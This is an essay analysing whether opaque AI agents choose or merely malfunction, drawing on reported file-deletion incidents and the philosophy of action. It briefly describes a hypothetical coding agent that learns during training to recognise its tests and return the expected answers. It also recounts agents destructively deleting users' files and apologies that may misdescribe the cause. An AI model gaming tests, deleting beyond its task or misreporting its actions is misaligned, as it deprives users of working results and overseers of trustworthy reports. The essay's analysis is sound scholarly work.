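# Can opaque AI systems be responsible for failures they did not decide on?

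## What is an opaque learned system, and what does it mean to be responsible?

When an AI agent deletes the wrong files, people ask whether it acted or malfunctioned. If it acted, it seems fair to ask for its reasons and perhaps to blame it. If it malfunctioned, it is like a lift that stops between floors, and people question whoever built, sold or used it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which description fits. Some hold that such a system is a tool and can only malfunction. Others hold that it is an agent, at least in how it functions. Still others hold that people can assign responsibility for the damage without settling the question.

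William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus after asking Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). He later recovered the files from Dropbox. Claude wrote to him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." In September, a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented the deletion as something the agent had done and apologised for, while SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gave a technical cause. A junction is an entry in one folder that leads to the contents of another, so a program that follows it while deleting can wipe files outside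 the folder it was clearing.

A single message can contain both ways of talking. The investor Nick Davidov alleges that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, deleted about 15 years of family photographs when he asked it to organise his wife's desktop (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*). The message that followed, which Futurism reproduced, included the words "I made a mistake" and then described a script that had run a delete command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". A script is a list of commands and does not think, so the wording of an apology is weak evidence about the process that led to the deletion.

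### How a network produces an output

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. Most of the systems at issue here are deep neural networks. Such a network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, called parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. Before training they are random, so the output is noise.

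Training adjusts the parameters to improve the output's score on a formula called the objective. In the first phase of training a language model, the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. In later phases they reward outputs that human raters prefer, or code that passes its tests. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the objective, but the training procedure sets the parameter values,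 and nobody writes in a rule such as "never delete a folder you have not opened".

The trained model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A sampling program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature, T, spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has half written a delete command and that three folder names could come next: "temp" with a score of 2, "old" with 1 and "photos" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 the chance of "photos" drops below 2 per cent. At the higher setting, roughly one run in eleven deletes the photos folder, even though the parameters and the request are the same each time. Drawing one output from several possible ones is output selection,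 which a roulette wheel also does. A decision requires more, and the tests for one need separate discussion.

Many current models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each token is added to the input for the next, so the written steps serve as working notes. They often read like deliberation, but researchers need experiments to find out whether they accurately describe what produced the output.

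An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as commands for reading, moving and deleting files. When the model's output contains a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished. If the model samples a few tokens that form a delete command, the program deletes the files. It is easy to establish that this is how the files were deleted, but much harder to establish why those tokens were probable.

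### Opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. One is that a company or state keeps the workings secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that judges in several American states consulted risk scores in parole and sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because it was proprietary. Another reason is that most people lack the expertise to read code. The same entry describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that massively overdosed six patients, three of whom died. One operator had grown so used to its cryptic error messages that she ignored them, but investigators with the right training could later examine the software and the company's procedures and list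 the errors.

Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from complexity that even experts cannot understand. An engineer may have every parameter of a network and every line of its training code, and may rerun the fatal step as often as she likes, yet still be unable to explain it in a way a person could follow. From here on, "opaque" refers to this kind. If the problem is secrecy or ignorance, somebody can explain what happened once the details are disclosed or a competent witness is found. With a large network there may be no such person, at least at present, although researchers have begun to explain fragments of what networks do.

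Being unable to predict what such a system will do is different from being unable to explain what it did, though people often confuse the two. The same encyclopedia entry describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, and saw it multiply far faster than he had expected. He failed to predict this, but anyone who could read the code could explain it afterwards. The reverse can happen with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its users can predict with great confidence that it will label a clean 7 as a 7, but they may not know how several million multiplications amount to recognising one.

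### The drunken captain and the storm

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "opaque". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story that uses the word in several senses. Johnson's *Responsibility* reprints it in full. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his final voyage he drank himself senseless night after night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone on it. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court held him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost. The captain himself survived, and he also bears moral responsibility for those who died.

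Hart found four senses of responsibility here. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. He used "role" loosely enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, as Karin Boxer notes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. In Johnson's example, a driver runs a stop sign because of a heart attack and causes an accident, but she may be entirely free of blame. Liability responsibility, which can be legal or moral, falls on whoever must pay, make amends or take the punishment. Under what lawyers call strict liability, it can fall on a company for a defective product even if the company did everything possible to make the product safe. Capacity responsibility is the ability to reason and to understand and control what one does,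 which is what the doctors were asked about.

The captain's remark about the storms is ordinary English and might have been true, but only in the causal sense of "responsible". Boxer points out that objects, forces, animals and events can all be responsible for an outcome in this sense. The storms had no duties towards the passengers, could not have been tried in court, and had no minds for doctors to examine.

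An opaque system can trivially be responsible for a failure in the causal sense. If the agent's output set off the deletion, the agent is causally responsible for it, whatever went on inside. The other senses are harder to apply. Baude gave Claude a task, which would be enough to create a role with duties between two mountaineers, but it is unclear whether it creates any for a program. It is disputed whether a network has the capacities that the doctors in Hart's story were looking for. Liability might attach to the system, or it might have to fall on a person or a company. Hart's captain is called responsible for the loss of his ship, though nothing in the story suggests that he decided to lose it.

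### Attributability, answerability, accountability

Moral philosophers have since subdivided the moral part of Hart's scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* summarises a debate with Susan Wolf in which Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's own values or character. Someone is accountable when others may properly make demands of them and respond with blame or sanctions if they fall short. Because sanctions hurt people, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. For example, if a man grew up in conditions that made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for others, his cruelty may still be attributable to him, but Watson thought there might be reason to moderate the blame.

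Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third conception, answerability. A person is answerable for a deed when others can properly ask for the reasons she took to justify it. According to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for other people, and someone can be responsible in one of these ways without the others. Shoemaker's example of attributability alone is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love shows her character, but it rests on no reasons that she could be asked to defend.

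Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. The mother in Shoemaker's example probably does have reasons, Smith says, in the history she shares with her son. The paper also objects that if people were responsible for any trait that explains their attitudes and conduct, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder would be responsible for their condition, which hardly anyone believes. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others.

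The disagreement matters more for machines than for people, because ordinary adults usually qualify in all three ways at once. If Shoemaker is right, a system that could not give reasons might still have something like a character, which its failures might express. If Smith is right, a system is not morally responsible for anything if nobody can sensibly demand a justification from it. The objection from obsessive-compulsive disorder seems strong, but it does not show that the three questions are the same, and it is useful to ask them separately.

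Smith also has a good test for when a demand for reasons makes sense. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since nobody chose their height for a reason. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, drew a similar distinction. He described responsibility at its most basic as the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. If a man knocks someone over because a third person shoved him, he can explain what happened, but the explanation treats him only as a heavy object that fell. The two reports of the 48,000 files differ in the same way. One explains the deletion by mishandled junctions, as one would explain a fall, while "I broke something" has the form of an answer from someone who did it. Language models easily produce sentences of that form, so the question is whether this one has any connection with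 what caused the deletion.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions. The agent must originate the action and have enough control over it, and must know what he is doing. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A man who is shoved fails the control condition. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect fails the knowledge condition, even though she caused the explosion. Some accounts add freedom to choose as a separate condition, while others treat it as part of control.

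Philosophers disagree about how much control responsibility requires. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, the process that produces the behaviour must be responsive to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks this kind of control because he would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it. The account does not require that the person could have done otherwise, but it does require some sensitivity to moral considerations.

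Coeckelbergh assumes that AI can meet neither condition, since it has no free will and is not aware of what it is doing. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, made so that he can move on to other arguments, and he does not decide whether it rests on the nature of machines or on social convention. His assumption is therefore not evidence that machines fail the conditions.

The same conditions apply to the people who build and use the system. A developer who could not have predicted a deletion may plead ignorance, but if she cannot explain it afterwards, she has no answer for the person who lost the files. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. How far ignorance excuses someone also depends on when the failure happens. When computer worms were new, a programmer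 whose worm got out of hand was arguably not negligent. Today, according to the Stanford entry on computing, nobody would accept his surprise as a satisfactory excuse.

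## What separates failing a standard from choosing an action?

A can opener that will not open a can has failed, but nobody thinks it chose to. People can call something a failure just because it falls short of a standard, but to call it a choice they need to know something about the process that produced it. Failures and choices are easy to confuse in AI agents, because a deleted folder looks much the same whether or not the agent chose to delete it.

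### Where a standard comes from

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, used a broken can opener to illustrate the puzzle that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. The opener may not open a can however hard anyone forces it, but it is still for opening cans. Likewise, a diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping. The philosopher Robert Cummins had explained a part's function as what it can contribute to a larger system. Millikan thought this helped explain how systems work, but it leaves out broken parts, which no longer have the capacity. It also includes too much, since clouds contribute rain to the water cycle, but a cloud that doesn't rain is not defective.

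On Millikan's own account, an item's function depends on its history. Very roughly, an item can have a function because it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain job, and it exists because they did it. Hearts, for example, exist because ancestral hearts pumped blood. An item can also get a function from its producer, if the producer's job is to bring something about by making items of that kind. Producers sometimes work in bad conditions, so they can make things that never do what they are for. Millikan accepts the odd consequence that if molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, and so nothing could count as its failing.

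With artefacts, most people would look to the maker's intentions instead. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that this view is fatally flawed, rejects current use as a substitute, and extends Millikan's historical approach to artefacts. But Paul Sheldon Davies argued that historical accounts make malfunction impossible. Roughly, if an organ counts as a heart only because it has what past hearts were selected for, then an organ without it is not a heart, and so cannot be a defective one. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, grants that the accounts need adjusting and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, meant to include broken members.

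For a trained network, these sources of a standard can conflict. Suppose a company wants working software and trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. During training, the agent writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. This earns the reward, so training strengthens the habit, which is a failure by the standard of the company's purpose but a success by that of the training objective.

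Millikan's account can support either verdict. The habit persists because earlier instances of it earned reward, which suggests that earning reward is its function. But engineers keep using the training procedure because it has given them useful programs, and the network could inherit that purpose from the procedure even if this training run went badly. The inherited purpose seems closer to what people mean when they complain of a malfunction, since a buyer would not be reassured to hear that the agent was doing exactly what training had rewarded. But the training history is probably the better guide to what the network will do next.

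A user's expectation is a weaker basis for a standard. Millikan distinguishes what a thing is for from what it functions as, and her example is a rock used as a paperweight. If the papers blow away, the rock has not done what its owner expected, but it has not malfunctioned. Expectation counts for more when the maker encouraged it, as when a company advertises an agent as safe to leave alone with a person's files. So the claim that a system failed is incomplete until someone specifies the standard. Whichever standard people use, falling short of it does not amount to choosing. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer with a wrong reading, which malfunctions but is not mistaken.

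### One deletion, four histories

Choosing an action requires something that failing a standard does not, as an invented example helps show. A student whose disk is nearly full asks an agent to delete a folder called "thesis_old". The agent issues a command that deletes "thesis", which holds her current draft. This fails the standard set by her request. The story has four versions, and the command is identical in each.

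In the misreading, a file listing breaks a long path across two lines, and the network processes the shorter name as the one the student gave. It does not represent which folder to delete as an open question. In the unlucky draw, the network assigns 97 per cent probability to continuing the name with "_old" and 3 per cent to ending it after "thesis", and the sampling program draws the ending. In the reflex, training has tied the "disk full" message so tightly to deleting the largest folder that the message alone triggers the command, and the network represents no alternative.

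In the comparison, the network represents three options: deleting "thesis", deleting "thesis_old", and asking the student. Deleting "thesis" would free the most space, but the student named "thesis_old" and may need the files in "thesis". The network gives more weight to space, so the agent deletes "thesis" and then empties the recycle bin to free the space.

All of this is stipulated. Whether any real network works like the comparison, and how anyone could find out, are further questions.

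### Acting

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, where an answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question that people ask one another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing, or knew of it only by noticing it. Nor does it apply to a man who knocks a cup off a table because something startled him, since he, like Gardner's shoved man, can say only what caused it.

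Whether an action is intentional depends on how we describe it. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* quotes a passage in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that he is sawing oak or that the plank belongs to Smith. He is doing only one thing, but he knows it only under some descriptions.

Donald Davidson's *Agency* (1971) turned this into the criterion that a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. A man may spill his coffee on purpose, which is an action. If he empties his cup on purpose, thinking that it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, although he did not intend it. If someone jogs his hand, it is not his action, even though one can still truly say that he spilled the coffee. Davidson also counted misreading a sign as an action, because although nobody can intend to misread a sign, the person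 was reading it in the hope of getting it right.

This complicates the student's case. If the agent can intend anything, then in the misreading case it meant to delete the folder she named, and deleting "thesis" was its act, just as spilling the coffee was the act of the man who thought it was tea. The unlucky draw looks more like the jogged hand, at least if the sampling program counts as outside the agent. If it counts as part of the agent, a hand tremor may be the better comparison. Either way, a failure can be an action without being a decision to do the thing that went wrong.

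Philosophers have criticized Davidson's criterion as both too broad and too narrow. According to Hist-Analytic's *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency*, Anscombe feared that the criterion would make tripping over the edge of a carpet an action, because the stumble happens while the person is crossing the room on purpose. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) argue that the criterion leaves too much out, because some human actions are intentional under no description and some agents are inanimate. If they are right, the program that deleted the thesis may well be an agent, but calling it one does little to show that it made a choice, because many things that have never chosen anything may also be agents.

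### Deciding

Mele (2011), in *Free Will and Science*, defines deciding to do something as actively forming an intention to do it. Deciding takes a moment, and it differs from both the deliberation that may come before it and simply wanting to do the thing. People also intend many things without deciding on them. Mele's example is Al, who unlocks his office door every morning and intends to do so without needing to decide to. If he heard a fight inside, he might stop, consider walking away, and then decide what to do. Mele believes all decisions about what to do arise partly from uncertainty about what to do.

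Al's habit resembles the network's reflex in the student's story, except that a fight would interrupt the habit and, as described, nothing similar would interrupt the reflex. His case also shows that a failure can be something other than a decision or a malfunction. If he absent-mindedly unlocked a colleague's door, he would have acted, and he might owe an apology, but he would not have decided to open the wrong door or malfunctioned.

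Mele's requirement of uncertainty may be too strong. The glossary for researchers in *Free Will Lexicon*, by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, allows that hungry people offered their favourite meal or a banana may be said to choose the meal, though they were never in doubt, only aware of more than one option. The glossary also includes the phrase "options or apparent options", which seems right. An agent that compares deleting files with moving them to an external drive can still choose, even if someone has unplugged the drive.

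Having several options in view is not sufficient either. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, imagines a system with a random internal trigger that keeps bringing up representations and recombining them. It can represent many things that are not in front of it, but it is only capable of something like involuntary mind-wandering. The goal of deliberation is to find an action that satisfies certain constraints, and an agent can pursue that goal badly. Shepherd's example is Dave, who is deciding between skimmed and whole milk and forgets that he promised his wife to stop buying whole. Dave is still deliberating. The agent in the comparison could likewise overlook that the disk holds the only copy of the thesis and still have made a choice.

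Davidson described the weighing itself more exactly in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* He wrote pf(a is better than b, r) for the judgement that a consideration r counts, prima facie, in favour of a over b. In the comparison there would be two such judgements:

pf(deleting is better than keeping, deleting frees the most space)

pf(keeping is better than deleting, the student may need the files)

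These judgements do not contradict each other, any more than "a falling barometer makes rain likely" contradicts "a red sky at night makes rain unlikely". Each is relative to its own ground, and neither settles what to do. A person who acts on a reason goes on to judge outright, because of that reason, that one option is better. Davidson used the gap between relative and outright judgements to explain weakness of will. A man may hold that everything he knows favours option b, yet judge outright that option a is better and do a. He is irrational, but he still has a reason for doing a. A decision therefore need not follow the balance of the agent's own reasons, so sacrificing a thesis for disk space can be a decision, even if it is a foolish one.

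### Reasons that cause, and intentions that last

Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he might also want a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells. Either wish would give him a reason to go. Davidson argued that the wish that explains the trip is the one that caused it. Other philosophers prefer to explain actions by their goals, without appeal to prior causes, but they also need a way to tell the reason someone acted on from one they merely had.

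Causation alone is not enough for choice, as Davidson saw. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he realises that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the fall, but he never chose to let go. Similarly, suppose a software agent compares its options at such length that the student's instruction drops out of the text it can process, and it then deletes the wrong folder because it no longer has the right folder's name. The comparison caused the deletion only because it was long, and its content made no difference.

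One family of replies requires the behaviour to be sensitive to the relevant information. The climber's hands would have slipped even if he had just remembered a safety latch on the rope. In a real choice, a person would have acted differently if the weighing had come out differently. Sensitivity comes in degrees, and in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza ask how sensitive the mechanism that produces a person's behaviour must be for that person to be responsible. Requiring the mechanism to follow every sufficient reason would be too strict, since weak-willed people are responsible too, but requiring only that some reason would have made a difference would be too lax. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that a shoplifter can meet the lax condition and still not seem responsible on that basis, a difficulty known as the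 problem of strange patterns. A file-management agent would have a strange pattern if it spared folders whose names begin with Q and was insensitive to everything else about them.

For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility requires a mechanism that recognises reasons in a regular pattern, including some moral ones, but it need only be able to act on some of them. Responsibility may require more than choice does, since a ruthless system with no grasp of moral considerations might still choose. But the regular pattern matters for choice too, because without it we have little basis for calling something a reason rather than just a trigger.

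Weighing options settles nothing if the result changes a second later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) explains, partly with artificial planners in mind, why creatures with limited time need intentions that last. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so he must work out how to get to the airport. This intention and his other plans together rule out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for instance, because he is meeting a friend. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does. He will drop it if he learns something important enough, but he does not keep reconsidering it, because that takes time and disrupts everything he has arranged around the plan.

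In the comparison, emptying the recycle bin is behaviour of this kind. The agent treats the deletion as settled and looks for what the deletion still requires. A stable but sensible planner would stop if it then found a note reading "only copy".

### A working test

Combining these accounts gives a four-part test. None of the philosophers proposed it in this form, and some would reject parts of it.

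1. The system represents more than one thing that it could do.
2. It compares them by something that works as a reason, meaning something that makes a regular and intelligible difference to which option comes out ahead.
3. The comparison causes the output, and does so through its content, so that a different result would have produced a different output.
4. The result holds and guides later behaviour, unless something relevant changes. For a choice carried out at once, it need only last until the act is complete.

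Only the comparison passes. The reflex and the misreading both fail at the start because the network represents no alternative. In the unlucky draw, the network ranks possible next tokens, which is not obviously a comparison of actions to take on a folder. Even if it is, the ranking strongly favoured the right folder and the random draw went against it, so no reason for deleting "thesis" produced the command.

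Whether the agent decided on what it did can depend on how the action is described, as with the man who saws Smith's plank. The agent might carefully compare deleting "thesis_old" with asking the student, settle on deletion, and only then misread the path and delete "thesis" instead. In that case it decided to delete a folder, but it did not decide to delete "thesis".

The test does not require consciousness. Mele accepts that people can have unconscious intentions, for instance when an experienced driver flips the indicator before a turn, and the *Free Will Lexicon* leaves the matter open. The test also does not require that deciding be something an agent actively does. Shepherd argues that it is, but reports that Galen Strawson regards most decisions as a kind of rational reflex. On Shepherd's view, it is hard to see what guides a person when she makes a decision, because she does not intend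 any particular decision when she sets out to decide. Shepherd answers that she attends to a plan, or to a reason for it, and recognises that it is time to settle on it. The test can stay neutral between these views because the weighing leads to the result on both.

The obvious objection is that this test counts too many things as choosing. A satellite navigation system represents several routes, compares them by travel time, displays the quickest and keeps to it until the traffic changes, but most people would hesitate to say that it chooses. Those who want to exclude it will probably say that travel time is a reason for the driver and not for the device. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what it takes for something to work as a reason. The test requires only that it play a role in producing behaviour. Anyone who thinks a reason must also mean something to the system will want a stricter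 test.

### Unpredictable is not the same as chosen

Unpredictability and choice are independent, so surprising behaviour does not show that a system has a will of its own, though people sometimes take it as a sign of one. A fair die is unpredictable and chooses nothing. An official who has turned down every bribe for thirty years is highly predictable, but she still chooses to refuse each time. She need not agonise over it for it to be a choice, since she understands what taking the money would involve and refuses because it would be corrupt.

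The other two combinations are just as common. An eclipse is predictable but nobody chooses it, while a friend torn between two good jobs will make a choice that even she can't predict. Randomness can also be part of a choice without replacing it. A shopper who has narrowed the shelf to two identical tins might as well toss a coin, but she still ruled out the other tins herself.

The same holds for the student's agent. At a sampling temperature close to zero, the unlucky draw almost never happens. The agent in the comparison might then delete the thesis on every run, which anyone could predict by running it again, and it would still pass the test. A higher temperature would vary its behaviour more, but it wouldn't make the agent any more capable of choosing.

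Being unable to explain an output is not evidence that it was or wasn't chosen. Mele once took part in an experiment in which subjects had to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. When no urge came, he began silently saying "now!" to himself and flexing at once. He could not have named the immediate cause of any particular "now!", but he saw no reason to conclude that he had not consciously decided.

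### The word "decision" in machine learning

Engineers use "decision" in a weaker sense, for the selection of an output. A simple spam filter scores an email with s = w·x + b, where x lists the email's features, w lists their learned weights, and b is a constant. It labels the email spam if s is above zero, and the emails that would score exactly zero form the "decision boundary". A "decision tree" is a chain of yes-or-no checks. For example, a program might check whether a file is more than a year old and whether it is larger than a gigabyte, and delete it if both are true. The program follows one branch to its end without comparing the possible outcomes. Neither term implies a choice in the sense of the four-part test. Similarly, when a bank says its software "decided" against a loan, it may mean only that the applicant's score fell on the wrong side of a cutoff.

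## Do trained networks make choices in that sense?

Some philosophers and engineers think that every trained network is like the bank's scoring software and only selects outputs, even when those outputs read like deliberation. Others think that some networks already meet reasonable conditions for choosing. A third group thinks both sides are considering the wrong thing, because whether a system is an agent depends on how others treat and interpret it.

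### The case against

Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. Much of the argument is about why their outputs are not choices. In outline, it runs:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
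4. Models built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, lack both capacities, and so lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here is a philosopher's term for being about something, and has little to do with doing things on purpose. A woman who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is thinking about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. Her thought means something to her however anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. The reading on Keshet's thermometer also seems to be about something, but its intentionality derives from the people who read it, so the thermometer can malfunction but cannot be mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences are like the thermometer's reading.

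A person who attributes an action to herself takes it as her own. If she intended to keep a promise, she can later recognise whether she kept it, and stand by what she did or disown it. Keshet finds nothing like this in a language model, because the computation that produces each output has no point of view from which to endorse or reject it.

Engineers can have the sampling program always take the most probable token, draw from the k most probable, or draw from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold. Keshet argues that a random draw makes a model's answers more varied but doesn't make the model their author, since an action is free because it belongs to the agent, not because nobody could predict it. Keshet says the same of reasoning models that generate several lines of thought and pick one, because they typically pick by likelihood, by agreement among the answers,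 or by a scoring rule that someone else supplied.

In an appendix, Keshet replies to four objections. The first is that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them works well. Keshet answers that this explains how people predict the system, not what it is. The second comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or on a chip. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists, however, also care about what happens between input and output. The third comes from compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if every event has a prior cause, and ask only that behaviour respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet can accept that, but denies that models respond to reasons at all. The fourth is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments.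 Keshet answers that a model may assert that people ought to keep their promises, and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two claims or treat either as binding.

### Testing the premises

Someone could accept the first two premises and still think that models make choices. A dog that hesitates between two paths and takes the one that smells of rabbit seems to choose, though it presumably has no concept of being accountable for what it does. Keshet's conditions may be the right conditions for responsibility, but a system could fail to meet them and still pass the four-part test.

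The third premise depends on what free will means, and Keshet describes it in two ways. The first, which draws on Sartre, is a capacity to determine one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone". The second is the ability to act for reasons and to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet says this ability does not depend on indeterminism. The argument needs only the second, which is also easier to defend, since it is far from clear that people have the first.

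Most of the weight therefore falls on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it partly with an account of training in which the model learns to predict the next token of human text, always working from the true preceding tokens and never from its own output. Sampling, on this account, comes in only after training. That is accurate for the first phase, but not for the reinforcement learning that now usually follows. In that phase the model attempts a task by sampling a whole sequence of tokens, a grader or a program scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A simple version of the update is

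θ ← θ + η(R − b)∇log p(attempt)

where R is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward, and p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to everything it wrote. Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts to free some disk space. One attempt lists a folder's contents before deleting anything, succeeds, and earns a reward of 1. The other three delete a file that the user needs and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes the successful attempt more probable, including the command that listed the folder, though nobody showed the model an example of listing a folder first.

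This undercuts Keshet's claim that the training objective captures only statistical regularities in language, because the objective here is whether the right files are still on the disk. It also weakens Keshet's argument, taken from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that a system trained only on text works with symbols defined by other symbols. An agent's delete command changes a real disk, and the next file listing shows the change. But reinforcement learning does not refute the premise, because engineers arrange the reward and can train very simple programs in the same way. Keshet could still say that the model's states mean nothing to it, however well training has fitted them to earning reward, but that claim would need support from something other than the details of training.

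Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but sampling is the last step. Any weighing of options would have to happen earlier, in the computation that makes "thesis_old" more probable than "thesis".

The fact that a network, at one level, only computes a probability distribution does not rule out choice. If it did, people could not make choices either, since at one level a person is only neurons firing. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that each of a person's cells is a "mindless mechanism". A neuroscientist can describe a voter's brain in terms of electrochemical signals, while a political scientist explains the vote by the voter's beliefs and desires, and neither description makes the other false. A computer can also be described at several levels, from electric currents through logical operations to a running application.

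The comparison shows that a low-level description does not rule out a higher-level one, but it does not show that one is available. A spam filter also computes a probability, and there is little more to it. There is abundant evidence that people's behavior can be explained by their reasons, but someone has to find such evidence for any given network. Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality could have a physical basis, so the comparison does not show that models have it, only that being computational is not enough to show that they lack it.

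Philosophers disagree about what would make a state meaningful to the system that has it. Keshet relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not sufficient for understanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have no literal meaning because meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Roughly, the state might carry information about the thing, have the right causal connection to it, share its structure, or have the function of representing it. If one of these theories is the correct account of human thought, Keshet needs a further reason to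 think that a model's states have only derived meaning.

### Explaining a system by its reasons

Dennett's standard is much easier to meet. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. Dennett thought that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and that nothing more is required. The stance doesn't help with a volcano, which physics explains better. It works well for a chess engine, because an opponent can predict that the engine will take an undefended queen without knowing its code. A thermostat qualifies in a rudimentary way, since it "believes" that the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but this description adds no predictions beyond those a simple wiring diagram provides.

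Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if humans produced text like a language model's, we would think they were acting intentionally, because they wanted to give cooperative answers. That explains why we so easily see language models as acting intentionally, but similar text can have very different causes.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. For List, successfully predicting a system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance is evidence of agency but not what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but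 is not the ability itself.

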